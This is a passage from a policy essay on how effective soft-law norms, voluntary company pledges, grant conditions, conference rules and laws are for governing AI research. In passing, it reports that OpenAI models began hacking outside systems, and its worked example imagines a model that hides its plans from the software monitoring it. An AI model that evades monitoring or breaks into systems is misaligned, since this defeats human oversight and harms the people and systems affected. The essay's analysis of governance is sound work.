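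NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examines a similar checklist at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. In the main programme, 53% of authors dismissed the question of whether they had discussed potential risks, which include dual use. Authors were supposed to explain each "no" answer, but in 44.9% of cases they wrote nothing or at most ten words. They complied much more with questions about how to reproduce the results than with questions about ethics.

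Jinnath and Zhao treat these as signs of carelessness, and for many papers they probably are. But a paper on parsing Latin verbs may have no risks worth discussing, and a correct explanation of why can be short, so a word count cannot show whether an answer was careless.

Only 10% opted out at NeurIPS, while over half dismissed the risk question at EMNLP. The figures are not directly comparable because NeurIPS also invited authors to describe benefits, which most people are happy to do. The format probably also mattered. A blank or silly paragraph in the paper itself embarrasses its authors in front of every reader, while few people look at a form. Drafters of AI norms should therefore prefer a short published explanation to a checkbox.

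All this evidence is about what researchers wrote. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they changed their research. It followed papers that reviewers at a third conference, ICLR, had flagged for ethical concerns and that were then rejected or withdrawn. It found later public versions of 446 of these papers and compared each version with the original.

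| What the authors changed about the flagged concern | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

The substantive changes included removing information that identified people, adding safety evaluations and restricting access to data. Nishi and colleagues read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version, when the reviewers no longer had any influence.

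The 17% could be too high an estimate of the flags' effect, because researchers also improve their methods between versions for other reasons, and there was no comparison with unflagged papers. It could also be too low, because the sample leaves out projects that authors abandoned over a flag. The sample also leaves out about 640 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, whose authors had the most reason to satisfy reviewers.

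*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeurIPS sent 13 technically strong papers with ethical flags to special advisers in 2020. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. Thirteen papers is a small sample, and some authors only had to rewrite a paragraph. But the difference from ICLR suggests that the power to reject a paper had more effect than the flag itself.

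### What companies did after making pledges

Researchers at Arizona State University found 634 soft-law programmes for AI published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 onwards. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, by two of the researchers, reports that only about 30% publicly mention any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That share overstates how many have working enforcement or implementation, because it includes internal committees and indicators, and a programme may mention a committee that never meets. The database also predates the best-known pledges on frontier AI.

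The White House obtained the first major set of voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments in July, another eight companies joined in September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated images and sound.

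Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each of the 16 companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

Scores varied widely from one promise to another. All 16 companies had reported on what their models could do, but such reports also promote their products. The average score for labelling was 84% among the eight companies whose models produce images or sound. The average was 34% for rewarding reports of flaws and about 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper also gives 22.9% for protecting weights, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public safety information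 with the government.

A zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves, so a company that kept excellent security secret would score zero for it. Some signatories barely develop models and have few weights to protect. The vague wording of the commitments also made scoring difficult, and two scorers working separately disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores before discussing them.

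The audit also cannot show what the pledges changed, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023 or similar companies that had not signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Commitment might also improve conduct over time, but the two groups signed only two months apart.

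The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are easier to check because they include a deadline. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025, according to the text reproduced in ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20.

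By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six, including France's Mistral AI, had published none. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones.

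Here there is some sign that the pledge had an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that over half of the frameworks date from 2025, the year of the deadline. Upcoming laws may also have encouraged companies to publish. Anthropic's framework cannot have resulted from the Seoul pledge, since the company published its first version in September 2023.

Publishing a framework counts as formal adoption, but the frameworks' contents vary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and gave them low marks. Many of the commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. This is a serious problem for the strongest promise made in Seoul, not to develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below a set threshold. If the threshold is vague,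 a company can always say it has not reached it.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them from 2026. Revision is sensible in a fast-moving field, and the Seoul text allows it if companies publicly explain their reasons. But an auditor who checks a company only against its current policy will miss any promises dropped from earlier versions.

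The frameworks did influence later law. Stelling and colleagues observe that legislation increasingly treats them as a way to hold companies accountable, and California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. So the Seoul commitments may turn out to have had more effect by giving lawmakers a model than by changing what the signatories did in 2025.

The European Charter for Researchers, which the European Commission issued as a non-binding recommendation in 2005, covers much of the same ground as the 2017 Recommendation. Universities and institutes can endorse it, and those that compare their own practices with it and publish a plan for improvement can earn an award from the Commission. The award helps employers recruit, which gives them a reason to take part. But the number of endorsements or awards measures formal adoption and does not show whether a researcher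 who objects to a project is any safer than before.

### Whether binding treaties do better

If non-binding norms change little, the obvious alternative is binding law. A team led by Steven Hoffman, a co-author of the study on health workers, spent ten years collecting evidence on whether treaties achieve their aims and published the results in 2022. Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team went through 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations. In an interview in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, another team member says that only about 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, had enough detail to combine statistically.

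Treaties on trade and finance had measurable success, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian crises and maritime matters did not, and some of these may have done harm. Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team's own summary, reports that treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, tended to be more effective, while those with mechanisms for complaints, oversight or transparency did not.

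This suggests that turning a weak text into a treaty would probably not make it effective, because a binding treaty on AI research with no penalties would resemble the kind that usually failed. The results for oversight and transparency also cast doubt on the reporting system that UNESCO relies on.

Two features of the evidence make the case for enforcement less certain. Governments that expect to break a treaty will avoid one with penalties, so enforceable treaties may do well partly because the governments that join them already plan to comply. Trade is also unusual. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that countries exchange concessions in trade agreements, so each has an interest in holding the others to their side of the bargain. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. Norms on AI research are more like human rights treaties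 in this respect, because if an American lab publishes a dangerous method, a British lab cannot sensibly retaliate by publishing another.

Hoffman also reports that the treaties that had an impact seemed to achieve it by socialising governments into new norms. The team found much smaller effects from ratification and none from a treaty's entry into force. If that is right, it helps the case for soft law, because some of the benefit comes from negotiating and agreeing on a standard, which governments also do when they adopt a recommendation. The finding may not apply to AI research, though, since the treaties that worked were mostly about trade and finance.

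The movement of health workers offers a more direct comparison. After the WHO code, there was no notable improvement in the countries with the worst shortages, and the number of doctors trained in sub-Saharan Africa who worked in the United States was still growing by 5.4% a year in 2013. The UK had introduced its own code in 2001. Recruitment agencies that broke it could no longer supply staff to the National Health Service, the country's largest employer, so they had far more to lose by ignoring it than governments had by ignoring the WHO code. The share of new doctors in the UK who had trained abroad fell from 74.7% in 2003 to 45.2% in 2007. Many other things affect migration, as Tam and colleagues acknowledge, and the UK code may not have been the main cause of the fall.

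### When non-binding norms have worked

Companies complied best with promises that were easy to keep and publicly visible, such as publishing a framework or describing what a model can do. They also did well on labelling AI-generated images and sound, for which six of the eight companies concerned helped run a shared industry standard. In the successful cases where people gave up something they wanted, somebody usually controlled access to something they needed, such as a place at a conference or contracts with the health service. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives a similar example from stem cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows agreed standards.

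Reputational pressure seems to change conduct less than its supporters hope. Only 3 of the 44 respondents to the survey on health workers considered voluntary codes an effective way to change national policy, although one Australian respondent thought that wealthy countries were too proud to let themselves be exposed as exploiters. Another pointed out that different people do the reporting and the recruiting. The same mismatch would exist between ministries and AI labs.

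Researchers disagree about how much transparency achieves. Wang and colleagues want companies to publish what they have done to keep each commitment, for example six months after making it. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* recommends combining governments' own reports with independent review. Yet Hoffman's team found no link between such mechanisms and success. This may be because publishing information changes conduct only if somebody can act on it. Customers and regulators can punish a company in ways that readers of a treaty report cannot punish a government. Researchers still need transparency to study compliance, since much of the uncertainty about the White House pledges comes from what companies did not publish.

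This suggests that companies would readily follow the parts of a recommendation on AI that involve publishing something, such as an appeal route or a standard exit agreement. They would probably need more than a recommendation to let engineers leave valuable projects without penalty, because doing so is expensive and mostly invisible to outsiders.

None of the studies can follow a norm all the way from awareness to reduced harm.

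| Kind of study | What it can measure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | awareness and perceived effects | people who know the norm are more likely to reply |
| Count of signatures or published policies | formal adoption | a policy may have no effect in practice |
| Analysis of impact statements and checklists | whether people applied the norm on paper | writing about harm is not the same as preventing it |
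| Experiment with invented situations | intended behaviour | nobody has anything to lose |
| Audit of company disclosures | disclosed behaviour | no baseline, and secrecy looks like failure |
| Comparison of a paper's successive versions | changed behaviour | other causes of change |
| Combined analysis of treaty evaluations | outcomes, including harm | governments choose which treaties to join |

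### How to test an AI text

The simplest improvement would be to measure conduct before the text takes effect. In the two years between mandate and adoption, a university could survey researchers at AI labs and record what each lab publishes. Repeating the measurements a year after adoption would show what had changed. If some governments urged their labs to follow the text and others did not, comparing the two groups of labs would help separate the effect of the text from general trends in the industry.

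A lab could also run a randomized experiment. Suppose it has 40 research teams. In January, it gives 20 of them, chosen at random, a short training session on the right to refuse work, with examples and the name of someone to contact. The other 20 get the session in July. In June, an outside researcher asks everyone whether they know where to report a danger and counts the objections each group has raised. Unlike the experiment with the ACM code, this would record real decisions. Teams talk to each other, which would make the effect look smaller than it is, so it would be better to train all the teams in an office at the same time where possible. Every team should have the right to refuse work throughout the experiment, with only the date of the training differing.

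It is much harder to test whether a norm reduces harm, because the worst events are rare. If AI research led to one serious incident every two years and a new norm halved the rate, the expected number over 20 years would fall from ten to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By then the technology would also have changed greatly. Governments will therefore have to judge such norms mainly by whether they change behaviour, and rely on argument and expert opinion to decide whether the new behaviour is safer.

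## Attaching consequences through funders, conferences, companies and law

A UNESCO recommendation carries no sanctions, but bodies that can impose them can adopt its wording. A funder can make a norm a condition of its grants, a conference can reject papers that ignore it, a company can include it in contracts, and a parliament can set a fine for breaking it. American biologists worked under grant rules of this kind in the 1970s, and they had largely asked for the rules themselves.

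### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to form a committee and consider writing guidelines. The NIH formed the committee that October.

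About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended, and the NIH issued its guidelines 16 months later, on 23 June 1976.

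Scientists who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines or risk losing it. Later versions also required any institution with NIH support for recombinant DNA research to apply them to all its research of that kind, whoever paid for it. Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost grants for trying recombinant DNA on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without his university's approval. The NIH could also change the rules without going to Congress, and it relaxed them considerably from January 1979, when the dangers had come to look smaller.

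The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on people who wanted its money, which left out companies that never applied for a grant. Genentech, the first well-known company built on recombinant DNA, started two months before the guidelines came out. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none. In 1980 the NIH added a procedure for companies that chose to comply. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied the guidelines to all recombinant DNA work there, including work in companies.

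Frontier AI starts from a worse position, because companies do nearly all the work, whereas universities did most of the early recombinant DNA research. The Asilomar organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda and focused on accidents, which scientists had an interest in preventing because they would be the first to fall ill. By contrast, a researcher who publishes a dangerous AI method mostly puts strangers at risk.

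### Grant conditions

The 2017 Recommendation already covers funders, so a government could begin with the research councils it controls. In the EU, for example, the European Charter for Researchers is non-binding, but Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, requires grant recipients to take all measures to implement the Charter's principles. The European Commission can reduce or end a grant if a recipient breaks the grant agreement. Applicants must also answer ethics questions, including a section on AI, and security questions, which deal with misuse of results.

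A funder can change its conditions at the next grant round, usually within a year or two, and those conditions can cover researchers' conduct as well as their output. But ending a grant over a professor's treatment of a student who refused dual-use work could also end the student's salary. Funders may therefore hesitate to do it, and a smaller sanction, such as barring the professor from the next round, would be a more credible threat.

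Grant conditions apply to universities, research institutes and the companies that join publicly funded projects, but not to most frontier AI work. Governments could extend the conditions a little by also attaching them to free time on public supercomputers, which academics and small companies want but companies that spend billions on their own data centres do not need.

In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics, launched a $15 million programme to help mathematicians deal with AI. Anthropic and OpenAI contribute cash, tools and computing power. Torres (2026) points out in *No. 031*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science, that the two companies are helping to pay for community standards meant to govern their own tools. A programme like this may produce good standards, but it is unlikely to set conditions that burden the two companies.

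### Conferences and journals

Machine learning conferences can reach company researchers, who still want to publish and to be seen there. The main ones all have some form of ethics rule:

- NeurIPS in 2025 rejected papers that came without its checklist, which includes questions about harmful effects and about safeguards for models or data with a high risk of misuse. Answering "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection.
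- ICML asks for an impact statement, but offers authors a stock sentence to use if they have nothing particular to say.
- ICLR requires everyone who takes part to follow its code of ethics.

At all three conferences, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Authors take a flag much more seriously when the chairs are willing to reject the paper, as the 2020 round at NeurIPS showed.

Journals have a more explicit ground for refusing dangerous work. In 2003 a group of journal editors, including those of *Science* and *Nature*, agreed that a paper should be changed or not published if an editor concludes that its potential harm outweighs its potential benefit to society. They were thinking of biological weapons, but the test would apply equally well to a paper describing a method for automated cyberattacks.

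Conferences can rewrite their rules every year, faster than any other body discussed here except companies. They mostly judge papers, but they can also punish conduct. In 2025 CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted, because each had an author who had badly neglected their reviewing duties. A conference could in principle also reject papers by an author who had retaliated against a colleague for reporting a danger, but it would need a way to establish the facts, and programme chairs are volunteers with thousands of papers to handle.

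The bigger limit on conference rules is that a company lab that dislikes them can put the paper on its own website, where it will probably get more readers.

### Rules that mathematicians wrote for themselves

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of 2 June 2026 is a recent test of what researchers can achieve without governments. Mathematicians drafted it as a community initiative addressed to individuals, institutions, governments and industry, and it had 2,616 signatories that month. It overlaps with paragraph 16 of the 2017 Recommendation, including on freedom of conscience and withdrawing from harmful work, and adds disclosure of AI use and human authorship. The preamble mentions UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science among related texts, but not the 2017 Recommendation.

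Sorger (2026), secretary general of the International Mathematical Union, announced the union's support for the Leiden Declaration when it came out. According to the declaration's news page, *Nature* followed on 18 June with an editorial that urged other fields to develop their own rules. In the European Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), the society's executive committee called the declaration a valuable contribution but declined to endorse it, partly because the committee wanted more attention to the opportunities that AI may create.

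The Declaration had little visible effect on AI companies. OpenAI expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people with concerns, including signatories, in an announcement of ten new mathematical results. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a second declaration objecting to companies using famous open problems as a benchmark. Tao (2026), one of the 25, invited others to sign it. OpenAI published its next large batch of results less than a month after the second declaration.

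Disclosure has done better, because journals can require it. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) examined all 152 new papers in two areas of mathematics during one week in September. Of these, 85 (56%) had no statement on whether AI was used, 53 disclosed using it for the mathematics itself, 8 disclosed using it for other purposes such as language, and 6 stated that it was not used. De Bie then wrote to every paper's authors and received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement.

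He also reports that Springer told the editorial board he serves on that AI statements would become mandatory for new submissions by the end of the year. The publisher had already issued new guidance for authors, reviewers and editors, described in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance*. If Springer meets the deadline, disclosure will have gone from a request by mathematicians to a requirement at a large publisher in about seven months. The Declaration may not be the reason, since publishers have worried about undisclosed AI use for years. But the change shows how quickly a norm can become enforceable when an institution already has the power to enforce it.

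Publishers cannot attach consequences to the part on withdrawing from harmful work, because they never see the projects that mathematicians refuse to join.

### Safety policies and the White House Accord

A company's own rules bind everyone who works there, including people who never publish or apply for a grant. They can cover any kind of conduct, and the company can discipline staff who break them. But the rules are hard to enforce when the company itself breaks them, and it can change them whenever it likes.

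The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an attempt to make several companies promise the same things at once. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, and neither is any company from outside the United States. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control over frontier models:

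1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on the board committee, which they "will aim to" have meet by 31 January,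 according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These deadlines are easy to check, which is an improvement on most earlier pledges, but they mainly cover setup. As Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company hires its own auditors, and the listed commitments don't include publishing the auditors' findings.

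Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws that keeps a tougher regime possible. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026), so its report would be due around the end of January. The companies therefore have some reason to look conscientious until then.

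The Accord is about models and contains nothing on refusing work or publishing results. That seems a mistake even by its own aims. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who arrives once a year depends on staff willing to repeat such warnings, and the board committee needs a way to hear from those staff directly.

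Voluntary public promises can have legal consequences. US consumer protection law forbids deceptive business practices, and securities law forbids misleading investors about things that matter to them. A company that falsely told investors it had an independent auditor could be sued, even though hiring one was voluntary.

### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act carries the largest fines. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, and providers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

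The Act does not cover most research. It exempts most work done before a model goes on the market, as well as models developed and used only for scientific research. A company that used a powerful model only to speed up its own experiments could argue that the Act did not apply. The exemption protects academic freedom, but it excludes much of the work that this kind of norm is meant to address.

The details are in a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, or it must find another way to show it. The code is perhaps the best current model for a UNESCO-style text on AI, because it is voluntary but ignoring it makes a company's legal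 position harder. The EU can also update the code without reopening the Act, which took over three years to negotiate.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and to explain any important change within 30 days. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally, so the law covers some work that the AI Act does not. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

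New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to the California law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

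For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion. A single $1 million penalty in California would be 0.002% of revenue. The two state laws must therefore work mainly through publicity and the threat of stricter rules.

Federal policy in the United States has changed faster and less predictably. On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that placed requirements on AI developers. Seventeen months later, he signed an order for voluntary reviews of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The White House (2026) has also proposed a national policy framework, still only a proposal in July, under which Congress would override state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. If Congress agreed, a norm that had taken years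 to get into state law could lose its legal backing at once.

| | Funders | Conferences and journals | Companies | Legislatures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is reached | universities, institutes, companies in funded projects | anyone who wants to publish there | everyone who works for the company | developers above a size or capability threshold |
| Sanction | loss of a grant, or exclusion from the next round | rejection of the paper | discipline for staff; for the company, mostly bad publicity | fines, court orders |
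| How fast the rule can change | one to two years | a year or less | immediately, in either direction | years, though codes and definitions can change sooner |
| Researcher conduct or products | both | mainly papers, occasionally conduct | both; the Accord covers only models | mainly products and company procedures, plus protection for whistleblowers |
| Main gap | frontier work that companies pay for themselves | results that nobody submits | breaches by the company itself | research before a product reaches the market |

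### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has two newer forums on AI, neither of which can punish anyone. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other participants. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. They summarise evidence but may not prescribe policy, and their mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

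The panel could help people write the annexes of an AI text. If it concluded, for example, that models above a certain level can run cyberattacks unaided, an annex could cite that finding so that governments would not have to argue about the facts. The panel would not solve the problem of American absence, since the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel's membership in February 2026.

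### Following one norm through all four routes

One norm is that anyone who withholds a paper must give the decision and the reasons in writing and allow an appeal. Suppose a researcher at a large Californian lab and a professor at a Dutch university find that one of the lab's models can hide its plans from the software that monitors it. The lab refuses to let them publish and says only that the timing is wrong.

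If the professor has a Horizon Europe grant, the funder could have required a written publication agreement before the project began. Many universities already refuse contracts that let a company veto a paper, but accept a delay of a month or two so that the company can file patents. The professor could then rely on the agreement, and the university's legal office could use it to argue for publication. The requirement would cover the joint project, but it wouldn't cover work the lab's researcher did only with colleagues at the lab, because no grant would be involved.

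A conference can do almost nothing directly for researchers whose employer blocks a paper, since it has no paper to review. It could, however, require companies to have an appeal procedure before they can sponsor the conference or run a recruitment stand. Labs pay for these because they compete for graduates, and a company that lost its stand would have to explain why to the people it hoped to hire. This would be better than requiring company authors to confirm that their employer has an appeal procedure and rejecting their papers if it doesn't. That would punish researchers for their employer's secrecy, and the lab might be content to see fewer papers.

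The norm would first take effect through the company's own rules. If the researcher's contract promised a written decision within 30 days and an appeal, she could enforce the promise in court or, more likely, in private arbitration, without any new law. She might win little money, since the loss from a delayed paper is hard to value, but the lab would have to give its reasons. The auditors hired under the Accord could also pick 20 refused papers at random and check whether each had a written reason that matched the paper's contents. The board committee could then ask about those that failed. For now, the auditors could do this only if the company voluntarily widened their task.

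Part of the norm is already law in California. When a developer removes material from a document that SB 53 requires it to publish, it must describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years. The rule does not cover research papers, and the law gives researchers no way to appeal when a developer withholds one. But a legislature could extend the rule to unpublished findings about catastrophic risk in one short amendment. The developer could still refuse to publish, but it would have to record a reason, which an attorney general might later compare with the paper.
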